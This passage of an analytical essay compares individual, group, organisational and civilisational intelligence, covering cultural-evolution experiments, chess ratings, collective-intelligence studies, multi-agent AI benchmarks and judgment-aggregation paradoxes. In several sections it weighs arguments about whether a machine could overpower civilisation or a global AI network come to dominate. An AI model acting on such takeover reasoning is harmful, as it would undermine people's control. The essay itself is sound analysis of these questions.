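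Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups did worse. Derex (2014), in *Derex et al. reply*, answered that Andersson and Read had treated group members as if they behaved independently. He estimated that a lone player would have an 80 percent chance of sticking to the arrowhead, the simpler of the two tools. At that rate, the chance that at least one player makes the net is 36 percent in a group of two and 97 percent in a group of sixteen, even if nobody becomes more skilled. Individuals in larger groups did seem somewhat more likely to make the net, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment is therefore better evidence that larger groups are less likely to lose a difficult skill than that they make their members more able.

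In another experiment, paper planes improved over the generations when each participant saw planes made by one other person, but not when they saw planes made by two or four. The extra examples may have overloaded participants' memories. Outside the laboratory, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that larger populations had more varied and more complex tools among 40 farming and herding groups. The evidence for hunter-gatherers is weaker.

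The critics dispute only the effect of group size, not the importance of culture itself. In *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, Derex and Boyd (2015) found that individual reasoning mattered a great deal for inventing things in a computer game, but that groups could make more complex things than any isolated person in the same time.

Henrich's model also shows why what holds for people may not hold for machines. People need large groups partly because they lose so much skill when they copy each other. Software can be copied exactly, which makes α zero, so a machine would not need hundreds of learners to preserve a skill. But exact copies never improve on the original by luck, so improvements would have to come from another source.

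### The chimpanzee comparison

Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet relies repeatedly on a comparison between humans and chimpanzees. As an argument about machines, it has five steps:

1. Humans have far more power over the world than chimpanzees.
2. They have it because their brains are better.
3. So better brains can bring far more power.
4. Machines could surpass human brains by as much as human brains surpass those of chimpanzees.
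5. So machines could have far more power than humans.

Yudkowsky often used the comparison for a more modest purpose. Chollet had argued that if brains determined how well people solve problems, people with exceptionally high IQs would take over the world, and they do not. Yudkowsky answered that all humans have nearly the same brain, so differences between them reveal little about what a very different mind could do. Even the cleverest chimpanzees do not build rockets, yet humans have walked on the Moon. This is a good reply to the claim that much greater ability is impossible. Predicting that machines will have such ability requires all five steps, and the second is the most doubtful.

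Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argued that the decisive differences between humans and chimpanzees were language and technology that each generation improves, since chimpanzees have neither. He called these "zero-to-one" differences, meaning that the step from having none to having some cannot be repeated. People can already predict the movements of the planets very accurately, for example, so a better mind could improve the predictions only slightly, a far smaller change than going from no physics to modern physics. For the same reason, he did not expect future machines to be as incomprehensible to people as people are to chimpanzees. He quoted Hanson's remark that goldfish fail to understand humans mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract thought.

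The history of our species counts against step 2, because most of the growth in human power came long after the brain had reached its present size. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years but has farmed for only about 12,000 and written for about 5,000. The writer David Chapman, whom a contributor quotes in the forum thread *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, goes too far when he claims that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, since early humans cooked their food and made tools that no chimpanzee could make. Yudkowsky's own example also counts against step 2. People in 1517 had the same brains as people today, but he observed that someone from that time would not recognise the design of an air conditioner as a way to cool a house, because they would not know how pressure affects temperature.

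But no group of chimpanzees has built a culture like ours, however long it has had. So a better brain was necessary, but its effects took a very long time to appear. The same thread points out that the comparison rests on a single case. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than leopards, yet leopards sometimes kill them, so there is no general rule that the cleverer species takes control.

The lesson for machines depends on why the delay was so long. Early humans had to invent nearly everything themselves, whereas a machine can start with what people have already written down. In *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, the philosopher Neil Levy argued that machines relying on processing power alone are unlikely to outcompete humans intellectually, but that nothing prevents machines from having a culture too. He thought such machines would have a reason to keep humans flourishing, because groups reason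 better when their members think differently. This is not very reassuring, since machines might get enough variety from each other.

Vinding may well be right that language and cumulative technology can begin only once, but a difference of degree can still let one side overpower another. When Spain conquered the Inca Empire in the sixteenth century, both sides had language, cities and technology that had developed over many generations. Disease and local allies helped the Spanish greatly, but so did steel and horses. The conquest also supports Vinding's view that power comes from more than brains.

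### Chess ratings

Step 4 assumes that there is a lot of room above human ability. Vinding used chess to question a scale that people sometimes picture, with chimpanzees at 60, the least intelligent humans at 90, Einstein at 100 and future machines hundreds of points higher. In chess, the difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts their results. A beginner has a rating of about 300, and the human record is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Vinding cited estimates that the best possible machine would reach about 3600. On these figures, the best human is about 2,600 points above a beginner but only about 700 below the best possible machine. He added that computers took more than four decades to go from beating novices to beating the world champion in 1997, with about a million times more computing power by the end.

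A ceiling of 3600 is doubtful, because the strongest chess programs are already rated around that level and new versions continue to beat old ones. Those ratings come mostly from games between programs, so they are not strictly comparable with Carlsen's. Still, the exact number matters little to the argument. If the ceiling were 4000, Carlsen would be about 1,100 points below it, less than half his distance from a beginner.

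It is less clear that the ratings measure the right thing. Most of the gap between a beginner and a champion comes from years of practice and study. The range of ratings therefore reflects culture as well as natural ability, and is weak evidence of how much better a brain could be. Chess also has an unusually low ceiling, because even a perfect player can do no better than win, and may only draw against strong opponents. Vinding himself noted that chess is a limited game and does not represent all abilities. Science and engineering may leave much more room for improvement.

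A small gap in ratings can still mean a large gap in results. A player's expected share of the points against an opponent rated d points higher is 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)). At 718 points below a machine rated 3600, Carlsen could expect less than 2 percent of the points, so he would lose almost every game. But this assumes that both sides start with the same pieces. Carlsen would probably win if he had an extra queen, and a contest between one machine and the rest of the world would also start with unequal resources.

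## The organisation: when a group outdoes its members

A person who would lose to a machine on their own might do better with other people's help. Hospitals, laboratories and companies routinely do things that none of their staff could do alone, and some writers already call companies superintelligent for this reason. But committees also make decisions that most of their members would have known to avoid. So whether an organisation can do more than a person depends on how its members work together.

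### What groups gain and lose

Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive scientist, treated a ship's bridge as a single unit when he studied how a US Navy crew tracked their ship's position near the coast. One sailor on each side of the ship sighted landmarks through an instrument and telephoned their directions to a third sailor, who wrote them down. A fourth drew a line on the chart for each direction, and the ship was where the lines crossed. Three lines rarely meet at one point, so they usually formed a small triangle. If the triangle was large, the crew knew that somebody had made a mistake.

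None of the four found the position alone. The sailors outside could not see the chart, and the one at the chart could not see the landmarks. A trained navigator could have done every step, but only by running back and forth while the ship moved on. The group had an advantage because it could do several things at once and see in several directions.

The crew gained from dividing labour, pooling what each person could see, and catching errors. Division of labour matters even more at a chip maker such as Intel, which uses computers to design chips for better computers, because nobody could learn every skill the company needs.

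Groups can correct their members' errors by voting. Suppose three people answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote will be right 78 percent of the time. With eleven people, it will be right 92 percent of the time. But if ten of the eleven just agree with whoever speaks first, the group will be right only 70 percent of the time, the same as one person. Voting can also make a group less accurate than its members if they are wrong more often than right. If each of three people is right only 40 percent of the time, their majority will be right 35 percent of the time.

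Groups can also search in parallel. If ten chemists each have a 10 percent chance of finding a drug that works, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65 percent, provided that they don't all try the same compounds and that they can recognise a success.

Communication takes time, however, and the number of possible conversations grows much faster than the group. A group of 5 contains 10 pairs of people, and a group of 50 contains 1,225. A manager can reduce the number of conversations, but must then understand and summarise everyone's work. Incentives can also conflict. A sales team that earns a bonus for every order may promise deliveries that the factory cannot make. Even if both departments are full of capable people, the company won't pursue its goals coherently, as an agent in the strong sense would.

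Evans and colleagues gave the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the economy. They concluded that the system was "functionally more intelligent than he was". The scribe's ignorance is weak evidence for this, since people also fail to understand the weather, which is not intelligent. Better evidence would be that the system distributed grain more successfully than any scribe could have without it.

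### A general factor for groups

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a single statistical factor, general intelligence. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, looked for the same pattern in groups. They randomly assigned people to 40 groups of three, which worked together for up to five hours. The groups solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgements and negotiated over limited resources. Each group then played checkers against a computer.

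Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. One factor accounted for 43 percent of the variation in the groups' scores, and the next for only 18 percent. In tests of individuals, the first factor usually accounts for 30 to 50 percent. In a second study, of 152 groups of two to five people, the first factor accounted for 44 percent. The two studies had 699 participants in total.

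Woolley and colleagues called the factor *c*, for collective intelligence. In the first study, a group's *c* correlated 0.52 with its performance at checkers, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The members' average intelligence correlated only 0.18 with that performance, and the highest member's intelligence only 0.13. Neither was statistically significant, but with 40 groups a correlation has to reach about 0.31 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. In the two studies combined, *c* had weak but significant correlations with the members' intelligence, of 0.15 for the average and 0.19 for the highest.

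The second study ended with an architectural design task. Among 63 people who did this task alone, the correlation between intelligence and performance was 0.33. Among groups, the correlation between members' average intelligence and performance was 0.18 and not statistically significant. Working together seems to have weakened the link between intelligence and performance.

How members interacted may explain part of this. *c* was higher in groups whose members were good at reading emotions from people's eyes, and lower in groups where a few people did most of the talking. Groups with more women also had a higher *c*, largely because women did better on the emotion test. Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict *c*.

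*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) combined 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor. This is much stronger evidence than the first two studies gave, although Woolley and her colleague Thomas Malone were authors of both papers. In the 2021 analysis, the way a group collaborated was the best predictor of *c*, followed by the members' individual skill. According to Carnegie Mellon University, where some of the researchers work, collaboration was about twice as important. The factor may have parts. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) analysed a set of groups of the same size and found that a hierarchy of three factors, for memory, attention and reasoning, fitted the data well.

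Other researchers have found weaker evidence for *c*. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, combined eight independent samples with 857 groups and found a correlation of 0.26 between *c* and performance on other tasks, which accounts for about 7 percent of the differences in performance between groups. Only five of the samples took the members' own intelligence into account. According to *High-performing teams*, Graf-Drasch and colleagues argued that a single factor exists only for well-structured tasks such as logic puzzles, and that tasks involving planning, conflict or creativity seemed to need several. Groups that meet online do not always show *c*, according to LSE Business Review's *‘Collective intelligence’ is not necessarily present in virtual groups* (2017).

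Bates and Gupta (2016) made the most direct challenge in *Smart groups of smart people*, arguing that group scores come from the members' IQ. They tried to replicate the original result in three studies with 312 people. According to a forum summary of the paper, individual IQ explained around 80 percent of the differences in group performance. Rowe and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.06 between members' IQ and group performance, which would explain less than 1 percent. Their estimate came from only five samples, and they warned that it was too early to conclude that collective intelligence matters more. Because these two estimates are so far apart and each is based on so few groups, the larger analysis by Riedl and colleagues is a better guide. It found that individual skill matters but is secondary.

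If *c* is real and mostly reflects how people work together, a group has a property that nobody could find by testing its members one at a time, which is a good reason to test the group itself. If Bates and Gupta are right, however, an employer could predict a group's results by testing its members separately.

But neither result shows whether groups can do more than their members. Four people can carry a piano that none of them could lift alone, even if this is predictable from how much each can lift. Similarly, a group's problem-solving might depend entirely on its members' IQs and still far exceed what any of them could do. *c* compares groups with each other, so it could be just as strong if every group did worse than its best member. A separate line of research, which the review *Collective intelligence in teams* calls "synergy", deals more directly with what people gain by working together.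 To find out whether a machine could outperform a company, we should compare the machine with what the company achieves, whatever explains it.

### Kasparov versus the World

In 1999, Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, beat a team of thousands of people who coordinated in an online forum and were led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky discussed the game in MIRI's reply to Chollet, who had argued that no single AI could match what civilisation achieves with billions of brains. Since Kasparov had defeated thousands of times as much brain matter as his own, Yudkowsky concluded that beating a thousand human brains does not take a thousand times the processing power of one. He thought the team scaled badly because speech is a slow way to connect brains.

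The game shows that a group's ability isn't simply the sum of its members' abilities, but it shows little about how much groups gain in general. It was only one game, and a team as strong as Kasparov could easily have lost it. Most of the players would have done much worse against him alone, so the team may have been far stronger than its typical member. The team had come together for this game, whereas companies and armies spend years improving how they coordinate.

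Chess also gives groups few chances to use their advantages. All the players can see the whole board, so nobody has private information to contribute. They must agree on one move at a time, which makes the work hard to divide. A thousand people who study the same position will mostly repeat each other's thoughts. Building a processor, by contrast, requires far more knowledge than anyone could learn in a lifetime.

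Yudkowsky also questioned whether it matters that a system is one individual, since he thought a hundred agents that together behave like one agent with coherent goals would have the same practical consequences. This is a fair point about danger, but such coherence is hard to achieve. Many organisations lack it because their members want different things. He expected artificial minds to avoid many of the problems of "squishy little brains yelling at each other". People can now test part of this expectation by building teams of AI agents.

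### When several AI agents beat one

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams on six sets of tasks. An agent here is a language model that works through a task step by step, using tools such as web search and reacting to the results. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every arrangement had the same tools and instructions and roughly the same total amount of computation.

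They tested four kinds of team:

- In an **independent** team, the agents work separately, and the system joins their answers without comparing them.
- In a **centralised** team, a lead agent hands out the work and checks the results.
- In a **decentralised** team, the agents debate until they reach a consensus.
- A **hybrid** team has a lead agent, but the others can also talk to each other.

The results depended heavily on the task. The last column below gives the change relative to a single agent, so the rise from 34.9 to 63.1 percent for centralised teams on financial analysis appears as +81%.

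| Task | Success of one agent | Change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Research on the web | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% (independent), −19% (centralised) |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

On average, teams did 0.3 percent worse than single agents. They did best at financial analysis because the work divides easily. One agent could read the news about a merger while another read the company's official filings and a third assessed the effect on its operations. In Minecraft, a game in which players craft objects from materials, each step depends on the one before. A single agent could look up the recipe for a wall, put the stone in place and craft the wall in three turns. A team assigned one agent to find the recipe and another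 to check the materials, which every agent could already see. The teams then used much of their limited computation on messages.

Communication generally added many turns, each a single step of reasoning and response. Single agents took about 7 turns per task, centralised teams about 28 and hybrid teams about 44. Kim, Gu and colleagues estimated that turns grow roughly with the number of agents to the power of 1.7, so doubling the team more than triples the turns. At that rate, ten agents would need about 157 turns, but this is an extrapolation, since they tested teams of no more than nine.

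Teams did better when their members checked each other's work. Independent teams succeeded at 37 percent of tasks overall, compared with 46.6 percent for single agents and 46.3 percent for centralised teams. The paper also reports that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times, but these figures measure extra work caused by failures of coordination. The share of tasks that failed rose much less, from 53.4 percent for single agents to 63 percent for independent teams.

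Kim, Gu and colleagues suggested, as a rule of thumb, that adding agents tends to make results worse when a single agent already succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time, because there is less left to gain and the agents still have to coordinate. They consider this their most robust finding, but the exact threshold comes from a statistical relationship that they downgrade to a "directional pattern" after stricter checks. Their results include exceptions in both directions. Decentralised teams improved on a single agent's 62.9 percent at office work, and centralised teams did worse than a single agent's 34.4 percent on command-line tasks. Whether the task divides into separate parts seems to matter more than how well a single agent does.

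The study held total computation fixed, so each agent in a team had less of it than an agent working alone. This is a fair way to test how best to use a fixed amount of computation. But a company that hires ten more people gets ten more brains, and a team of agents whose total computation also grew might gain more from parallel search. The agents also communicated in ordinary language, so each had to compress what it knew into messages, much as people do. Kim, Gu and colleagues noted that models might one day share their internal states directly, which could make communication more efficient. The results are therefore evidence that agents in 2025 did not combine easily, but weaker evidence about future machines.

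### One model that argues with itself

A single model may also get some of the benefits of a group. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one that studied AI agents, proposes that these chains work like a debate among several voices, which it calls a "society of thought".

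They gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to several models without this training. Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then looked for signs of conversation in the texts by counting questions followed by answers, changes of viewpoint, disagreements and attempts to reconcile different views. R1 was 34.5 percentage points more likely to ask and answer its own questions than DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same family without the reasoning training, after allowing for R1's longer texts. Gemini also identified separate voices with different personalities and expertise. It found five in one of R1's answers to a chemistry problem, including a sceptic who rechecked assumptions.

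Kim, Lai and colleagues tested this kind of judgement on 1,196 real debates with the speakers' names removed. Gemini estimated the number of speakers well, and when there were two, it assigned 82 percent of the words to the right speaker. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test could not show whether Gemini would also find several "speakers" in the notes of one person who often changes their mind.

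Next, they tested whether the conversation helps. They took a smaller model derived from R1 and found a feature of its internal activity that responds to words such as "Oh!" in conversation. They strengthened this feature while the model solved arithmetic puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. (One answer is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.) The success rate rose from 27.1 to 54.8 percent, and it fell to 23.8 percent when they suppressed the feature. The model also checked its answers more often when the feature was stronger.

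This is good evidence that the feature affects reasoning, but not that the improvement comes from imitating a group. Randomly chosen conversational features helped by only about 4 percentage points more than randomly chosen features of other kinds, so most of the improvement was specific to the expression of surprise. A person working alone also says "oh, wait" when they notice a mistake, and the feature may just have prompted the model to look for mistakes.

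The strongest evidence that conversation helps comes from training. Kim, Lai and colleagues rewarded a small model for correct answers and proper formatting, and its texts became more conversational, even though they didn't reward that. They also prepared some models with dialogues and others with monologues, using the same problems and correct answers. After 40 steps of further training, a Qwen model prepared with dialogues solved about 38 percent of the puzzles, versus 28 percent for one prepared with monologues. For a Llama model, the figures after 150 steps were 40 and 18 percent. An unprepared Qwen model eventually caught up with the one prepared with dialogues, so for Qwen the benefit was mainly faster learning. The models were all small, with about 3 billion parameters, and the puzzles were simple.

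Kim, Lai and colleagues did not take sides on whether the text is a discussion in a simulated group or one mind imagining a discussion. Evans and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, called it "a community conversation". It is a single agent by the definition in Kim, Gu and colleagues' study, because one model does all the reasoning and has access to everything it has written.

The voices give the model some of a group's advantages, since they propose alternatives and correct errors. But they all come from the same trained model, so they have no separate knowledge to pool, and they take turns rather than working in parallel. They also avoid most of the effort groups spend on communication, because each voice can read everything the others wrote. It is therefore more accurate to call this one model using a method that also helps groups. As with Otto's notebook, the choice of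 description does not change what the model can do.

### People and machines together

Evans and colleagues expect people and AI agents to work in many mixed groups, which they call "centaurs". One person might direct many agents, one AI might serve many people, and the same person might join several groups in a day. They argue that more powerful AI will come from richer groups of this kind rather than from one enormous mind.

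A mixed group may not outdo its best member. Suppose a doctor gets 80 percent of yes-or-no diagnoses right, a program gets 90 percent right, and their mistakes are independent. On average, they will disagree on 26 of every 100 patients, and the program will be right on 18 of those. If the doctor makes the final decision, the pair will do better than the program alone only when the doctor picks the right answer in more than 18 of the 26 disagreements. Settling the disagreements by coin toss would give 85 correct diagnoses in 100, better than the doctor alone but worse than the program.

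The better the program becomes, the harder it is for the doctor to improve on its diagnoses. If it were right 99 percent of the time, the doctor would have to judge about 96 percent of the disagreements correctly to avoid making the results worse. But the doctor can also examine the patient, gain their trust and authorise an operation. A program may be unable to do these things however accurate its diagnoses are, so the pair can still do more than either alone.

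## Civilisation: whose goals, and how to measure them

The main conceptual objection to choosing civilisation as the unit is that, if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, anyone who calls civilisation intelligent has to say whose goals they mean. Civilisation includes about eight billion people who want different things, and many of them want things that others are trying to prevent. By contrast, it is easy to score what a doctor and a diagnostic program do together, because both serve the same goal of finding out what is wrong with the patient.

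### Why voting does not settle it

One answer is that civilisation's goals and beliefs are whatever most people favour. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) showed that majority judgments can contradict each other even in a group of three perfectly rational people.

Suppose three health ministers are considering two statements about a new disease. P is "the disease will spread around the world", and Q is "the new vaccine works". They have agreed to order the vaccine if both statements are true.

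| | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| First minister | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second minister | Yes | No | No |
| Third minister | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each minister's answers are consistent. But if the group adopts the majority view on every question, it holds that the disease will spread, that the vaccine works, and that these are not both true. No minister believes all three. Whether the group orders the vaccine depends on whether the ministers vote on the two reasons or on the order itself.

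List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. In one of their examples, three employees who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electric shocks. They will do it only if the danger is serious, the guard works and they can bear the loss of pay. Each employee doubts a different one of these conditions, so all three oppose the plan. But two of the three accept each condition, so a group that reasons from its majority views will adopt a plan that every member opposes.

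The problem need not be rare. If the ministers decided by tossing coins, their majority views would be inconsistent in 6 of the 64 possible cases, or about 9 percent. With a very large number of ministers, the figure would approach 25 percent, because separate majorities would accept P and Q about a quarter of the time, while only about a quarter of the ministers would accept both. Real opinions are less random, and the problem disappears if the ministers can be ordered from left to right so that the supporters of each statement are all on one side of its opponents. The majority then always agrees with the minister in the middle, whose views are consistent.

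Replacing majority voting with another rule does not help. List and Pettit proved that no rule can always produce a complete and consistent set of group views, including everything that follows from them, if it must also meet three conditions:

- It works for every combination of views that rational members might hold.
- It gives no member more influence than another.
- It treats all statements alike, so that the group's view of a statement depends only on who accepts it.

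Groups can avoid the problem if they give something up, whether by letting a chairman decide, voting only on the reasons and deducing the conclusions, or leaving some questions open. A company can do this fairly easily because it has directors and rules about which decisions come first. Humanity has no directors, and people disagree about which questions should come first.

Goals raise a similar difficulty. In a later paper with the same main title, *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2004), List and Pettit compared their theorem with established results about combining preferences. The best known is by the economist Kenneth Arrow, and a simple example shows the kind of trouble it concerns. Three countries share a fund, and rank three ways to spend it:

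- Country A prefers vaccines to flood defences, and flood defences to a telescope.
- Country B prefers flood defences to a telescope, and a telescope to vaccines.
- Country C prefers a telescope to vaccines, and vaccines to flood defences.

If the plan is to buy vaccines, B and C will vote to pay a small fee to switch to the telescope. A and B will then vote to pay the fee again to switch to flood defences, and A and C will vote to pay it a third time to return to vaccines. The countries end up with their original plan and less money, so the majority does not behave as if it had sensible goals, even though each country has them.

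A civilisation may still have goals, since people often agree, and on some matters nearly everyone does. But adding up what people want does not automatically produce a set of goals for the whole, so a claim about a civilisation's ability is incomplete without a stated set of goals.

### The Moon, a pandemic and an arms race

"Civilisation's ability" can mean at least three different things:

1. What people could do if everyone cooperated on one goal.
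2. What civilisation does for its members' separate goals.
3. What civilisation does as an agent that pursues goals of its own.

The 1969 Moon landing is a popular example of human ability. In MIRI's reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky wrote that humans can walk on the Moon and octopuses cannot because humans solve a much more general problem than octopuses do. But an unprotected human on the Moon would die within minutes. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) pointed out that people can achieve their goals in only a very limited range of environments, and that almost all their plans would quickly fail in interstellar space or the deep sea. The astronauts survived because of equipment that roughly 400,000 people had helped to build.

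Those 400,000 people were about 0.01 percent of the world's population, so everyone working together could presumably have done much more. Nobody knows how much more, because ten times as many engineers would not have reached the Moon ten times as fast. The landing did a lot for people who wanted to see it happen, and much less for those who would have spent the money on hospitals. The agent was the American space programme, whose engineers redesigned the spacecraft and carried on after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, like Flint's builders putting a wall back up. The programme was in a race with the Soviet Union, so it would be odd to treat the landing as a goal of civilisation as a whole.

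The Covid-19 pandemic shows a larger gap between what people could do and what they did. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and regulators had authorised the first thoroughly tested vaccines by the end of the year. The billions of doses given in 2021 served the goals of a great many people, but by the end of that year fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received any. Some governments tried to eliminate the virus while others only tried to slow it, and several restricted exports of medical supplies that other countries needed. It is hard to find one goal that explains all these actions. By contrast, countries on both sides of the Cold War worked together and eradicated smallpox.

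In an arms race, countries can use their abilities in ways that are wasteful for civilisation as a whole. Suppose two countries each produce 100 units of goods a year, and each devotes 30 of them to weapons only because the other does. If they could trust each other, they would be just as safe without the weapons and would have 200 units for everything else instead of 140. Each country may be pursuing its own safety coherently, but the two together are not pursuing any goal that requires the weapons.

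Given these distinctions, Vinding's argument needs an extra premise, as does the argument he criticised. The aircraft, power stations and economy he cited are evidence of what civilisation does for its members. But he concluded that no single machine is likely to overtake civilisation, and the result of such a conflict would depend on how much of civilisation's ability people could use to defend themselves. His conclusion may still be true, since people can resist without acting as one agent, as when each bank protects its own accounts.

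### Does civilisation look coherent from outside?

Yudkowsky says that a hundred agents can count as one if they look coherent from outside. By this standard, we can test whether civilisation is an agent without looking for a central planner. Disagreement within civilisation is not a problem in itself, since people also have conflicting desires, and we still treat them as agents because they mostly settle on something and do it.

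Civilisation achieves some goals reasonably well. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out gases that damage the ozone layer, and eventually every country joined the agreement. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas had been rising for several years. Researchers traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions then fell again. To an outside observer, civilisation would have looked like a system that had a target and corrected itself when it went off course.

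Climate change shows that a system can move steadily in one direction without having a goal of doing so. People have been adding carbon dioxide to the air for two centuries, so the same observer might conclude that humanity wants a warmer planet, though hardly anyone does. Flint's question of whether a system recovers from disturbances is a better test. If a cheap source of clean energy cut emissions to zero, few people would work to raise them again for the sake of warming. But when a recession cuts economic output, governments, banks and companies all try to restore it. By this test, economic growth looks much more like a goal of civilisation than warming does, even though most of the people involved only want to keep their own jobs and profits.

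Civilisation behaves like an agent to different degrees for different goals, and overall it is far less coherent than most people. Governments subsidise fossil fuels and also pay companies to stop using them, and rival armies spend much of their money countering each other's weapons. Anyone who treats civilisation as equivalent to a person or a machine when arguing about who will shape the future has to show that it is coherent about the particular issue at stake.

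### Global brains and self-regulating planets

Some writers think civilisation as a whole is, or is becoming, something like a mind. Heylighen's *The Global Brain as a Model of the Future Information Society* (2017) described the network connecting people and technology as a nervous system for a social superorganism covering the Earth. This network is still emerging, and the idea is partly a proposal for how people should develop it to create a sustainable society.

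The philosopher Susan Schneider presents a more alarming version in *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024). She argues that increasingly capable AI systems will connect people, cloud computing platforms and everyday devices into one or more planet-sized networks. She expects these networks to process information, evolve goals and behave like agents, and she thinks many people are already becoming nodes in one. The AI systems need not resemble human minds. Chilson and Schwitzgebel explain that her argument includes "savant" systems, which are far better than humans at some things and far worse at others. Schneider also raises the "AI Megasystem Control Problem", which concerns whole networks of AI rather than one machine.

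According to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), the economist Glen Weyl believes that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. He compares it to the living planet of James Lovelock's Gaia hypothesis, a collective system that regulates itself.

Self-regulation is weak evidence of a mind, however. When the Earth warms, rocks weather faster and remove more carbon dioxide from the air, which cools the planet over hundreds of thousands of years. Nothing in this process has a goal in the strong sense. Markets regulate themselves too. After a bad harvest, the price of wheat rises and people use less of it, although most of them know nothing about the harvest. This is a remarkable way to process information, but it works because separate people pursue their own goals.

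The comparison with a nervous system also leaves out conflicts of interest. The cells in a body have nearly identical genes and usually survive or die together, so evolution favoured cells that serve the whole body. People, companies and countries can do well at each other's expense. A network can carry signals between them, as nerves do, without giving them a common purpose.

Schneider's claim is mostly about the future, so these objections do not refute it. The doubtful step is from a network that connects everything to one that has goals. Better evidence for that step would be a network that kept producing some result after the people and companies running its parts had tried to stop it. According to a response published in *Dialogue 11.1* (2015), a benevolent global brain could plausibly come to organise the world, but there is no strong argument that this is likely. Individual AI systems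 might become superintelligent and dominant first.

### Output, energy and science

If civilisation has no agreed goals, perhaps one can measure its general capacity to bring things about. The most familiar candidate is world output, the market value of the goods and services people produce in a year, which is now more than 100 trillion dollars. Vinding preferred it to IQ as an indicator of what an ordinary person can achieve. Because people mostly pay for things they want, world output is some indication of how well civilisation serves its members' separate goals.

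But world output weights those goals by how much money people spend on them. One person who buys a handbag for 1,000 dollars adds as much to it as a hundred people who each buy medicine for 10 dollars. It also leaves out most unpaid work, such as parents caring for their children. And the two countries in the arms race would have the same total output of 200 units whether they produced 60 units of weapons or 60 units of food and housing.

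Energy use avoids prices. In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed ranking civilisations by how much energy they control. The American astronomer Carl Sagan later turned this into a continuous scale:

K = (log₁₀ W − 6) / 10

where W is power in watts. Humanity uses roughly 20 trillion watts, which gives a score of about 0.73. Using ten times as much would raise the score by 0.1. Nearly everything people do takes energy, so this is a rough guide to what they could do if they cooperated. But it ignores how well they use the energy. An LED lamp gives as much light as an old-fashioned bulb for about a sixth of the electricity, so replacing every bulb in the world would lower humanity's score without making anyone's room darker.

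Scientific results may be a closer measure of ability, because knowledge lets people do things that they couldn't do before with any amount of money or energy. But results are hard to count. The number of papers keeps growing, and a paper may matter a great deal or not at all. *Study says AI narrows research focus* (Zou, 2026) reports on a team at Tsinghua University that began with a similar puzzle: AI was producing celebrated breakthroughs while other research had documented a decline in disruptive discoveries.

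Combining the measures in one index does not solve the problem, because the result depends on how they are weighted. Suppose world output rises by 20 percent while a measure of important discoveries falls by 10 percent. The index rises by 5 percent if the two are weighted equally, but falls by 2.5 percent if discoveries count three times as much as output. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that general intelligence has the same problem, because there are many possible goals and environments and no non-arbitrary way to weight them all. They add that intelligence cannot grow exponentially unless it can be measured on a single scale.

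This is a good objection to precise figures, but it does not rule out every comparison. If one system achieves every goal better than another, it scores higher however the goals are weighted. Today's civilisation comes close to this compared with that of a thousand years ago, which had no vaccines, telephones or aircraft. But it may do worse on at least one goal, surviving the next thousand years, because nobody in 1026 could have destroyed most of the world's large cities in an afternoon.

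### When individuals gain more than the whole

Recent studies of AI tools show why researchers can go wrong when they infer what everyone achieves together from what one person does. They may be tempted to do so because one person's actions are often easier to measure.

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI, and it found about 311,000. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and became research project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

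To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used another model to represent each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They measured how widely batches of papers were spread. The AI papers covered a range 4.63 percent narrower than the other papers did. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 percent less likely to engage with one another's work. The researchers compare this to climbers all taking the same route up a popular mountain, which may leave higher mountains unexplored. AI seems to draw scientists towards subjects with plenty of data.

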